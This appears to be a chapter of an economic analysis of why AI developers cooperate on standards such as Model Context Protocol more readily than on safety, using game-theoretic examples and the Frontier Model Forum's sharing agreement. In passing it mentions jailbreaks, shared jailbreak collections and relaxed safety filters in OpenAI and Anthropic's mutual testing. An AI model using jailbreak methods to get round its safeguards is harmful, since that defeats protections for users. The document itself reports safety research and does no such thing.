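Now suppose that a project makes an AI model less likely to help someone build a weapon, but doesn't lower costs or win customers. It adds nothing to the margin of the firm that does it, so even with a spillover of 0.8 it adds nothing to the rival's. The most profitable level of effort for each firm is then zero, whether they decide separately or together.

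In its most exact form, the complementarity explanation is that large spillovers give companies a reason to cooperate only on safety work that has commercial value. Rules about sharing costs or results make no difference to the rest, because it produces no gain for the firms to divide.

Companies do some safety research that no customer pays for, so the model must be leaving something out. The missing factor may be the motives of the people who run and staff these companies, or the cost of accidents, including those at other firms.

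### When one firm's accident hurts another

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms protect themselves adequately when their risk also depends on what others do. Their main case was airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it has no time to screen bags that arrive on another airline's flight. They note that the bomb which destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 had started in Malta and travelled through Frankfurt and London without another inspection.

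Kunreuther and Heal's model has two firms. Suppose an unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of causing itself a loss of 100, and a 0.1 chance of passing such a loss to the other. Protection costs 19 and removes the risk a firm poses to itself and to the other firm, but not the risk the other firm poses to it. A firm that suffers a second disaster loses nothing more. The loss and the cost of protection are roughly a tenth of those in Kunreuther and Heal's own example. The table gives a firm's expected cost.

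| | Other firm protects | Other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | 19 | 29 |
| Firm doesn't protect | 20 | 28 |

If the other firm buys protection, protection costs 19 and saves an expected loss of 20, so it is worth buying. If the other firm doesn't, protection saves only 18, because in a tenth of the cases where it would have prevented a disaster, one comes from the other firm anyway. The firm then does better without protection, at an expected cost of 28 rather than 29.

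So there are two stable outcomes, one in which both firms protect themselves and one in which neither does, and both firms prefer the first. Economists call such choices strategic complements, because when one firm does more, it becomes worthwhile for its rival to do more. Firms could then cooperate on safety without any gain in product value, as long as each had good reason to believe that the other was protecting itself.

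With these numbers, though, trust between the firms changes the outcome only when protection costs between 18 and 20. Below 18, each firm protects itself whatever the other does. Between 20 and 28, neither does, although both would be better off if both did. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't solve it, because a firm still saves money by not protecting itself even when it knows its rival will.

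That range widens with more firms if a single failure can hit all of them. A bomb destroys one aircraft, but a virus can spread from one unprotected computer to every machine on the network. With six firms, the same probabilities and this second kind of danger, a firm whose rivals are all unprotected buys protection only if it costs less than about 12. Between 12 and 20, its choice depends on whether it trusts the others to buy protection too. An accident at one AI company might well harm the others in this way if it brought strict regulation on the whole industry or frightened customers away from all AI products.

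Protection can also discourage others from protecting themselves, as in Kunreuther and Heal's example of vaccination. Someone surrounded by vaccinated people is unlikely to catch the disease, so they have less reason to get vaccinated. Similarly, a developer that can read a rival's published method for detecting misuse may decide to spend less on its own. Safety efforts can be strategic complements but aren't necessarily, and whether they are may differ between careful testing before a release and research that everyone can read.

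Kunreuther and Heal also considered how to move firms to the better outcome. If each firm had to pay for the damage it caused the other, it would buy protection at any price below 30. Courts would first have to establish where the damage started, which took investigators many months in the Lockerbie case. An industry association could instead require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. Airlines would take that threat seriously because they need each other's passengers. AI developers mostly don't depend on one another like this, so a safety body has less leverage over them.

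### Whether to share a finding

Protecting oneself is different from helping a rival do so. But if a rival's accident is costly, a firm has a selfish reason to help prevent it. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that its rival's model probably has too. It should tell the rival if

(fall in the rival's accident risk) × (harm that accident would do to the developer) > (value of the lead and secrets given up).

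Suppose, with invented figures, that the warning reduces the rival's accident risk by 0.02 and that an accident would cost the developer 500 through new regulation and lost trust. The warning is then worth 10 to the developer. If warning the rival means losing a lead and some secrets worth 15, the developer should stay silent. If an accident would instead cost the developer 1,000, the warning is worth 20 and the developer should warn the rival.

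The condition favours warnings about disasters that would damage the whole industry. A failure that merely embarrassed the rival might send customers to the developer, which would make the harm to the developer negative and give it two reasons to stay silent. The condition includes society's losses only to the extent that they fall on the developer.

A developer that would lose by giving away a safety finding can gain by exchanging it for a rival's. Suppose the rival has a similar finding that would reduce the developer's own accident risk by 0.02, and the developer would lose 1,000 if it had an accident. Receiving the finding is then worth 20. If both firms share, the developer gains 20 from the rival's finding and 10 from the rival's greater safety, and loses 15 by sharing its own finding. Its net gain is 15, compared with a net loss of 5 from sharing without receiving the rival's finding.

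Yet the developer does better still by accepting the rival's finding and keeping its own, which leaves it 20 ahead. The firms can still sustain sharing if they expect to trade again and would stop trading after a breach. Withholding then gains 5 now and loses 15 in every later round. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, even a one-in-twenty chance of discovery each time is enough to make sharing the better choice. A firm that could hide its findings with no risk of discovery would always gain by doing so.

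The timing of an agreement also matters. Hinloopen observes that a buyer can't easily value an innovation until the inventor has revealed some of it. This is especially true of a flaw in a model, since a description of the flaw may be the entire finding. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, call the sale of finished results "ex post cooperation", as opposed to an agreement made before the research. Two developers that sign an exchange agreement in advance don't yet know who will find what, so neither has a particular secret to protect. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 has this advantage, although members can still withhold findings once they know what they are.

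### An analysis of AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They defined a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety on the understanding that others will do the same. This is a more basic form of cooperation than joint research or an exchange of findings.

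Askell and colleagues accept that the market rewards some safety work, because customers prefer safe products and accidents damage a company's reputation. But customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, and many of the people it might harm are not customers. Competition weakens the remaining incentive. If being first is valuable, a company that spends less on safety gets ahead, and its rivals have reason to cut their own spending to keep up. The companies may then end up in about the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this argument assumes a first-mover advantage, which may not exist, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better.

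On their account, five things make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to do their part, it expects a large gain if everyone cooperates, it expects a large loss if nobody does, it would lose little by being careful alone, and it would gain little by being careless while others were careful. Their formula combines these by comparing the expected result of cooperating with that of defecting, given the probability *p* that the other company cooperates.

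The formula gives different answers for the two examples above. A firm offered protection at 19 should buy it if it believes the other firm is more than 50 per cent likely to buy it too. A developer deciding once whether to hand over its finding should keep it at every value of *p*, even 100 per cent. Building trust would therefore solve the protection problem, but the exchange of findings needs different payoffs or an expectation that the two developers will deal with each other again. Askell and colleagues also argue that cooperation is easier to sustain over repeated dealings than in a single one. They add that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round, just when cooperation would be most valuable.

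They propose correcting false beliefs about the risks and about rivals' interests, working together on shared research problems, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that keep high safety standards. They also say there was little joint research because companies didn't want to publish some results early, or at all, and found it hard to separate research ideas, data and code from their product plans.

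Askell and colleagues do not measure how AI companies behave, and they acknowledge that treating companies as simply cooperating or defecting is too crude. Their most useful evidence comes from other industries. American nuclear power companies run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and Askell and colleagues suggest this is because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties. A voluntary body without such a regulator more closely resembles Responsible Care.

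### Rival explanations and their predictions

If complementarity is the main reason rivals cooperate more on standards than on safety, they should readily share safety work that helps them sell their products, such as common defences against attacks on AI agents. Cooperation on safety work without commercial value should lag, even when the work is easy to observe, carries no legal risk and reveals no secrets. Other explanations predict different patterns.

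*Confidentiality.* A finding about a model can reveal how the company trained it or what it will release next. If companies withhold findings for this reason, they should share definitions, tests and summaries of incidents, whether or not these have commercial value, and hold back training methods and details of unreleased models. They should also share more when a trusted third party can receive the information and pass on only what others need. Safety findings that reveal nothing confidential and have no commercial value can help distinguish this explanation from complementarity, because companies should share them readily if confidentiality is the obstacle but be in no hurry if the complementarity explanation is right.

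Companies may hesitate to cooperate because they can't see whether rivals are doing their share. If that is the reason, they should readily agree to things that others can check, such as publishing a document or paying into a fund, but avoid promises about how carefully they test. They should also make deeper commitments once there are inspectors whom all sides trust, even if customers value safety no more than before. According to the study notes on Katz's model, it excludes this obstacle by assuming that firms can easily monitor each other's research spending. That assumption is more plausible for a joint laboratory with a budget than for the care a company takes before a release.

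*Antitrust risk.* Authorities have grounds for suspicion when competitors meet to discuss research. Hinloopen lists the danger that partners will go on to fix prices as the most important argument against joint research. The economist Michelle Sovinsky found that computer and semiconductor makers were on average 41 per cent less likely to join a research joint venture after a change in antitrust policy. She considers this consistent with some ventures having been used for collusion. If legal risk is holding AI developers back, they should cooperate least on limiting development and release dates, and more freely on test methods. Assurances from the authorities should then visibly increase cooperation, but they should not affect a company's decision to hold back its own model, which needs no agreement with anyone.

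Companies that agree on the value of safety may still disagree about which models are dangerous. Askell and colleagues warn that a company that sees little risk will see little reason to hold back, and that more cautious rivals will expect this and trust it less. This suggests that developers will agree on how to measure a danger long before they agree on how much of it is too much, and that those with similar views will form small groups. It also suggests that a serious accident that changed minds would increase cooperation quickly, even if the law, companies' secrecy and what customers will pay stayed the same.

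*Safety as a selling point.* A reputation for safety may be so valuable that a company prefers to keep its methods to itself. Under the earlier sharing rule for two firms, it should do so whenever its gain from being the only one with the methods exceeds half of the shared gain. For example, when a bank chooses the safer of two models, that model's developer gets the sale because the other model is less safe. Like the complementarity explanation, this one predicts that rivals will share little, but for the opposite reason, because it assumes that safety is very valuable to the firm that has it. If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to advertise their safety results, perhaps with unflattering comparisons to rivals, while keeping the techniques secret. We would also expect them to be least willing to share the safety work that matters most to customers.

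## Model Context Protocol: from one firm's release to a shared standard, November 2024 to December 2025

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Within five months, Microsoft and OpenAI had shipped support for it and Google had promised it. The economic models predict such quick agreement when the owner of a format gains little by keeping it private and rivals lose little by adopting it. Whether MCP met those two conditions depends on how it worked and what each company had at stake.

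Anthropic complained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source needed its own custom connection to an AI system. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had created the protocol. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, later said it began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's own teams faced. The company released it under an open-source licence, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) reported, so anyone could use it without paying or asking permission.

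### How MCP worked at release

The user sees the host, an AI application such as Claude's desktop app. Servers provide access to databases, calendars and other tools. Inside the host, a separate client manages the connection to each server.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* says that servers should be "extremely easy to build" and gives the difficult jobs to the host. The host decides which connections to allow, asks the user for consent and keeps the full conversation. A server receives only the information it needs and can't look into other servers. This division makes sense for a standard that needs thousands of toolmakers, because there are far more servers to write than hosts.

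Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, an existing format that lets one program run a named operation in another. Each message is a short text with labelled fields. A request carries an identifying number, which the response repeats so that the client can match the two when several requests are under way. A notification needs no response.

Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2024) describes the exchange that starts every connection. The client sends its name, the version of the protocol it supports (the first was 2024-11-05) and the optional features it can handle. The server replies with the same information about itself. If the server doesn't support the client's version, it offers another, and the client should disconnect if it can't use that one. Otherwise the client sends a notification that it is ready. An application with many features can therefore work with a very simple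 server, and their makers can add features without consulting each other.

Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts, which Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024) distinguishes by who controls them. The model chooses when to use a tool, such as a function that writes a file. The application manages resources, such as the contents of a document attached to the conversation. The user picks prompts, which are ready-made instructions that might appear in a menu. A server can also request a response from the host's model, which is called sampling, but the user must approve the request.

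Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024) includes sample messages for a weather server. After the opening exchange, the client sends a "tools/list" request. The server's reply describes one tool, "get_weather", which requires a location as text. The host passes this description to the model along with whatever the user types.

Suppose the user asks whether to take a coat in New York. The model has no data on today's weather, but it has the description of the tool, so it produces the tool's name and the location "New York" instead of an answer. The host should show the user what it is about to send and let them refuse. The client then sends a "tools/call" request with the name and location. The server looks up the weather, by whatever means its author chose, and returns text giving 72°F and partly cloudy. The host passes that text to the model, which can now answer the question.

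If the weather service rejects a request because the server has made too many, the server returns a result marked as an error, with an explanation. The model can read the explanation and try something else. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a different kind of error, which indicates that the client's message was wrong.

MCP doesn't cover how the host communicates with the model, so each developer could keep using its own version of function calling. MCP's label for a tool's inputs, "inputSchema", differed from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but a host can mostly handle this by renaming the field. OpenAI could therefore support MCP without retraining a model or changing the format its customers already used.

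The designers took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, a 2016 Microsoft standard that lets a code editor support many programming languages without separate software for each. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) acknowledges that the protocol itself can't enforce its principles on consent and privacy. The designers left enforcement to the companies that build on the protocol, and security problems followed.

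### How many connectors a standard saves

Without a standard, each application needs a separate connector for each tool, so 10 applications and 1,000 tools need 10,000 connectors. A shared protocol reduces this to 1,010 implementations, because each application and each tool implements it once. The saving depends on how many applications adopt it.

| Applications | Connectors to 1,000 tools without a standard | Implementations with a standard |
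|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,002 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,010 |

With only one application, the standard saves no work and adds an implementation. Once there are two applications, it saves nearly half the work. By this count, MCP was worth little to a company that used it alone, but Anthropic's own teams had several programs to connect, which is presumably why they wanted a common format before any outsider used it.

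A standard saves less labour than the figure of 10,000 implies, because nobody would have written all those connectors. A small software company would have written only one for ChatGPT and perhaps another for Microsoft's Copilot. Much of the benefit therefore comes from connections that would not otherwise exist, mostly to less popular applications. An eleventh application needs only one implementation to reach all 1,000 tools, which greatly helps a challenger but gives a market leader some reason to hesitate before adopting the standard.

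### Rivals adopt it

Anthropic released MCP with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other products, and said its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model could write new ones quickly. MCP therefore worked with products from Google and from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, before either company supported the protocol.

The first version of MCP ran servers on the user's own computer through Claude's desktop app, though Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted on the day of release that the specification already described connections over the internet. By that day, the payments company Block and the software company Apollo had built MCP into their systems, and the programming-tool makers Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph were working with it. None of these companies competed with Anthropic to train frontier models, so their early support is little evidence about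 cooperation between rivals.

The larger companies followed from March 2025, as their own announcements record.

| Date in 2025 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Microsoft | Added MCP to Copilot Studio, its product for building business assistants |
| 26 March | OpenAI | Added MCP to its Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, and promised support in ChatGPT's desktop app |
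| 9 April | Google | Promised support in its Gemini models and software kit |
| 19 May | Microsoft | Announced support in Windows and joined MCP's steering committee together with GitHub |
| 20 May | Google | Announced support in the Gemini software kit |
| 21 May | OpenAI | Let programmers connect its models to MCP servers over the internet |
| 6 October | OpenAI | Introduced apps inside ChatGPT, built on MCP |

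Google first used the protocol about six months after its release, two months later than OpenAI. OpenAI's adoption at first affected only programmers who used one software kit, but by October outside companies needed MCP to put an app inside ChatGPT.

The companies gave short and rather similar reasons. Sam Altman wrote on X that "people love MCP". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called it a good protocol that was "rapidly becoming an open standard for the AI agentic era". Both men pointed to its popularity, as one would expect if there were a network effect, but also if the companies were simply giving customers what they asked for.

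OpenAI (2025) gave a fuller explanation that December. It argued that fragmentation does more harm as agents take on real responsibility, and that without common conventions agents would end up in incompatible silos. Richard Seroter of Google Cloud said new technology needs shared standards if people are to adopt it widely. GitHub credited the protocol's openness, which had let GitHub and Microsoft help build it. The companies made these statements for publicity, and they were unlikely to announce that they had adopted a competitor's protocol because their own attempts had failed. Still, Seroter's reason is close to the economists' argument that compatibility enlarges the market.

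Google's actions are some evidence that it meant its promise to support MCP. On the day Hassabis made that promise, Google introduced its own protocol, Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. Google presented Agent2Agent as a complement to MCP, though it could have designed a competing way to connect tools. Later that year Google donated Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, and the resulting project included Amazon and Microsoft.

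### Counting servers and downloads

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the official Python and TypeScript software kits. The protocol's maintainers gave the same figures on the same day. Both Anthropic and the maintainers have an interest in the protocol's success.

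The figures are also weaker evidence of adoption than they appear. Software companies often rebuild their programs automatically and download the same kit each time, so the 97 million downloads could come from far fewer programmers. The Linux Foundation counted "published" servers, while Anthropic counted "active" ones, and a published server may have no users. Anthropic's directory for Claude listed just over 75 connectors at the time. Even if only hundreds of servers were useful, a developer could get access to them by adding support for MCP once.

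### The foundation

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a new body to hold MCP and two other projects. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the projects, according to the founding release (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The AAIF is a directed fund, meaning it has its own members, budget and board within the Linux Foundation.

OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, which is a convention rather than a protocol. A programmer adds a text file named AGENTS.md to a software project, with instructions for AI coding agents such as how to build the program and which tests to run. OpenAI devised the convention for its own coding agent, Codex, and released it in August 2025. By December, OpenAI claimed that more than 60,000 projects and agent frameworks had adopted it, including Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Block contributed goose, a free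 AI agent it had released in early 2025, which runs on the user's own computer and connects to tools through MCP. Block makes Square and Cash App and doesn't train frontier models, so its contribution is weak evidence of cooperation between frontier developers.

The AAIF began with 49 members in three tiers. The eight in the highest tier, platinum, were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither Meta nor xAI was a founding member, though either could use MCP without joining.

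Willison (2025) reported a platinum fee of $350,000 in *Agentic AI Foundation*. A later fee table from the Agentic AI Foundation lists that price for companies already in the Linux Foundation and $370,000 for others, with a limit of eight platinum members. Eight members paying the lower price would contribute $2.8 million in total. That is comparable to the Frontier Model Forum's revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year, so the fees are not evidence that these companies valued standards much more than safety. Their spending on engineers' time probably matters more, but they don't publish it.

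A platinum fee buys a guaranteed seat on the governing board, which controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. The board has no authority over the technical direction of projects already in the foundation, according to Model Context Protocol (2025), whose maintainers wrote that little would change for them. Funders can, however, help admit or reject new projects. The board appointed a technical committee with one representative from each platinum member to review proposals, as its chair, David Nalley of Amazon, explained in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026).

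Some programmers thought the donation was premature. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes one who said the protocol was barely a year old and still changing a good deal. He contrasted it with Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, which Google had given to another Linux Foundation body. Google announced Kubernetes in June 2014 and handed it over in July 2015, so it wasn't much older than the protocol. But the programmer was right that it rested on more experience, because Google had already run similar systems internally for about a decade.

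### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

By December 2025, Anthropic had little left to give away except control over the Model Context Protocol's future development and its name. An open-source licence already allowed rivals to use the published protocol, and Anthropic couldn't have started charging them for it.

It gave up the second of these. According to Model Context Protocol, MCP now belongs to LF Projects, a company within the Linux Foundation that sets trademark policy. Any change to the project's governance also needs that company's approval. Anthropic can't take back the name for its own version or quietly reserve seats for its employees.

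Control over the protocol's development changed much less. The project had already adopted a formal development process in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anyone may propose changes to the specification. Maintainers look after individual components, core maintainers steer the whole protocol, and lead maintainers make the final decisions. The core and lead maintainers meet every two weeks and publish their notes.

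The lead maintainers were Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers, the two Anthropic engineers who had created the protocol. They could veto any decision, and they appointed and removed the core maintainers. Soria Parra (2025) wrote these rules in *Model Context Protocol Governance* and described them as the way the project already worked. Seats belong to individuals rather than companies, so a maintainer who moves to a competitor keeps the seat. Soria Parra said this would prevent any single organisation from capturing the project.

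That safeguard is weak as long as one company employs everyone with a veto. Spahr-Summers later stepped back, and in April 2026 Den Delimarsky joined Soria Parra as a lead maintainer, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced. Delimarsky, formerly of Microsoft, was by then at Anthropic. Rivals are represented one level down, among the core maintainers, where Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services can vote but Anthropic's employees can overrule them.

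The open licence limits how far Anthropic can abuse this position. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could copy the specification and develop it under another name if the lead maintainers favoured Claude. A split would reduce compatibility somewhat for everyone, so the option to split is useful mainly as a threat. Companies that use OpenAI's request format for chat models cannot in practice make the same threat, because that format has no agreed specification to copy. Willison most wanted the foundation to take on that format, because dozens of slightly incompatible versions were in use. He wanted it to have a written specification and a set of tests, but OpenAI donated AGENTS.md instead.

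Neutral governance came too late to be the reason rivals adopted MCP. OpenAI adopted it four months before the project had any formal rules and more than eight months before the donation. Nalley also credited the AAIF's neutrality with making possible MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and dashboards inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from earlier work by OpenAI and an independent project. But on the day the AAIF began, OpenAI wrote that it had announced this collaboration the week before. The companies may have acted in expectation of the foundation, which must have taken months to arrange.

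### Testing the sharing rule

Under the sharing rule for two equal firms, Anthropic should have shared MCP if a private protocol was worth less than half as much to it as a shared one. Nobody has measured either value, and Anthropic never tried to keep MCP private. Its position in late 2024 suggests that a private protocol was worth little to it. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude, so a toolmaker with time to write only one connector would probably have chosen ChatGPT. Even OpenAI, with its larger audience, had given up its plugins in spring 2024.

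Anthropic could profit from MCP without any rival's support. Several of the programming tools that adopted MCP early let their customers use Claude. As those tools became more useful, their customers would use Claude more, and Anthropic charges for that use. This is Joel Spolsky's strategy of making complements cheap, and it explains why Anthropic would publish the protocol before OpenAI or Google had shown any interest. The protocol may therefore have been worth more to Anthropic without its rivals than one would guess from the number of connectors.

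Once Anthropic had released MCP, a world without it was no longer an option for its rivals, who could only adopt it or stay out. In the earlier two-firm example, where the technology is worth 1 to its owner if only the owner uses it and 6 to each firm if both do, a rival that stays out earns about 387 and one that adopts earns 484, so it should adopt unless doing so costs more than 97. In practice, adopting MCP took some engineering work and meant depending on a specification that Anthropic's employees controlled. Anthropic had published the kits, and the models' own formats could stay as they were, so the engineering was probably inexpensive by these companies' standards.

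As the market leader, OpenAI had the most to lose from a shared standard, because tools that work with any company's AI help smaller competitors catch up. But its own plugin format had already failed, so it had no large set of exclusive tools to protect. If people chose ChatGPT for its model or out of habit, they would keep choosing it even when Claude could connect to the same calendar. OpenAI might have resisted the standard had plugins succeeded.

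So the rule fits, but it depends on private values that nobody outside these companies can check. A simpler explanation, which also fits most of the facts, is that MCP was free and easy to add and programmers wanted it, so a company that sells to programmers would have supported it without thinking about network effects. Altman's remark seems to fit this explanation.

The simpler account does not explain why programmers wanted MCP. MCP was free and easy to add in November 2024, yet the largest companies did nothing about it for almost four months. In the meantime, toolmakers published hundreds of servers and popular code editors added support. MCP became worth having because others used it, which is the indirect network effect. The two accounts differ mainly on whether managers reasoned this way, but both lead to the prediction that managers adopt a format once enough tools exist for it.

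The simpler account fits AGENTS.md less well. Supporting it takes almost no work, since an agent only has to read a text file, and tens of thousands of projects already had one. Anthropic was a founder of the body that hosts AGENTS.md, but OpenAI's list of adopters in December 2025 didn't include Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which looked for a file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code was popular with programmers, and a private file name gives a popular agent a slight advantage, because projects that cater to it work a little less well with other agents. Such a refusal is consistent with the sharing rule. But Anthropic may equally have had more urgent things to do, since anyone who wanted both files could copy one in seconds.

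Both accounts treat the adoption of MCP as a decision each company made alone. When OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, it needed no promise from Anthropic and revealed nothing to it. The closest equivalent in safety is running a test that a competitor has published, which also requires no trust. Exchanging unpublished findings requires more of companies than adopting MCP did. The joint work on MCP Apps was closer to such an exchange, because OpenAI and Anthropic had to agree on a design before either could ship it. They began that work only after a year in which toolmakers had shown that the underlying protocol was worth extending.

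## Safety cooperation in the same months of 2025

The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in the same week of March 2025 that OpenAI adopted MCP. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic began testing each other's models. In July, researchers from five frontier developers put their names to a paper about monitoring what models write while they work through a problem.

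### The information-sharing agreement

Before the members signed, the FMF worked for about a year with their technical experts and lawyers to settle what one company could tell another and to set up legal protections for doing so. In the meantime, the FMF practised on findings members had already made public. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI had published reports on threats it had found. The FMF helped alert researchers at the other companies to both.

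The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, such as a jailbreak or a weakness to corrupted training data. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, and a member might share who is behind an attempt or what traces it leaves. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

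The three categories leave out much safety research, such as work on interpretability or scalable oversight. The agreement also seems to exclude ordinary failures such as made-up facts, because the FMF limited it to major risks to national security and public safety. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive what the others share. As the FMF describes it, the agreement contains no common rules for testing models and no limits on developing them.

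Vulnerabilities and threats also matter to a company's business, because attacks put off customers and a developer that loses its model to a thief loses its main asset. Capabilities of concern matter less commercially, since a company gains little when a rival's model becomes less useful to a terrorist. If complementarity is the main influence on what firms share, members should have exchanged mostly information about vulnerabilities and threats.

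The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) were still the only parties in May 2026, according to its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They do not include xAI or any developer based outside the United States. According to the FMF's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must publish its guidelines for managing the risks of frontier models, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale. It must also support outside evaluations and help fund the FMF for at least three years.

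The Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement for members is fairly low. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a company several months behind the leaders can qualify. xAI's models would probably meet this requirement, so the company's absence from the Forum is more likely due to the safety criteria or its own wishes.

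### What the members exchanged

In February 2026, almost eleven months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop material on "dual-use" prompts, including sets of test questions and documents on how models should respond. Dual-use prompts are requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. For instance, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack.

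The May 2026 brief went a little further and claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". But neither document gives the number of items shared, the date of an exchange or an example of a flaw that one company fixed after hearing from another. An outsider can't tell whether all six companies contributed or how often they exchanged findings. The only specific findings the FMF had named were the public Anthropic and OpenAI publications in its 2025 announcement.

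The FMF also has a stake in a good result, since representatives of its member companies sit on its board and the companies' fees pay for its work. In the May brief, it said it hoped to provide more updates over the coming months, but by September its *Publications* listed no further update on information-sharing.

Still, the sparse public record is only weak evidence that the companies cooperated little. Nobody should publish a jailbreak that still works, and outsiders see nothing when a company quietly fixes a flaw after a rival's warning. Members may have told each other far more through the FMF than OpenAI and Anthropic ever did over MCP. Confidentiality is a weaker reason to omit totals, since the number of warnings six companies exchanged in a year would reveal very little about any of them.

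The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had confirmed one exchange through the FMF, about attempts to copy the companies' models. Copying threatens the developers' revenue as well as safety, so this exchange fits the complementarity explanation. It provides little evidence about whether they also warn each other of risks that affect only the public.

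### Limits on use, and missing protections

A developer that learns that a rival's model has a dangerous capability, in biology for example, also learns that the capability is advanced, and may be tempted to pursue it. The agreement therefore restricts how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, repairing vulnerabilities, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. A company may also use the information to generate artificial training examples that close a known safety gap.

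These restrictions are hard to enforce because the company that supplied a finding can't see inside a rival's laboratory, where the same engineers may work on both safety and performance. The FMF says information-sharing depends heavily on trust. It warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage, and that unclear law worsens the problem. It calls for clearer frameworks and protections but doesn't draft any.

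One of the FMF's worries is that companies would have reason to keep quiet if taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a legal duty to report serious incidents to a government. If a developer told its rivals about a near miss, and a regulator later treated that message as proof that the developer knew of a reportable incident, the developer's lawyers would probably advise against sending another. The FMF therefore wants lawmakers to keep voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting separate.

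The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that companies need clear guidance on which security information they may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked for clarity about information that companies voluntarily give to government agencies, including when the public could obtain it (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He testified more than fourteen months after the companies signed an agreement that their lawyers had spent a year preparing. Either the lawyers had left some legal doubts unresolved, or the companies had kept the agreement narrow to avoid the doubtful areas.

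Legal risk may not be what holds the companies back from sharing more. They would benefit from legal protection even if they didn't intend to share more, and an industry body can be expected to ask for it. Better law could reduce the risk of penalties and lawsuits, but it would do much less to reduce the competitive disadvantage of telling a rival something useful.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

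OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early summer 2025 to run their own safety tests on each other's models and publish the results. Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July, and both companies published their reports on 27 August. They showed each other their results before publication. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) says they did this to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings.

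Each company tested models that the other was already selling. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public APIs, but each company relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its models. Those filters would have blocked parts of the tests and hidden some of the models' own behavior.

The two companies did not have quite equal access. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's report quotes passages in which Claude Opus 4 did so. Anthropic could not run any tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. It also did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, after Anthropic had finished. By the time the reports came out, both companies were selling newer models and could say they had made progress on some of the faults.

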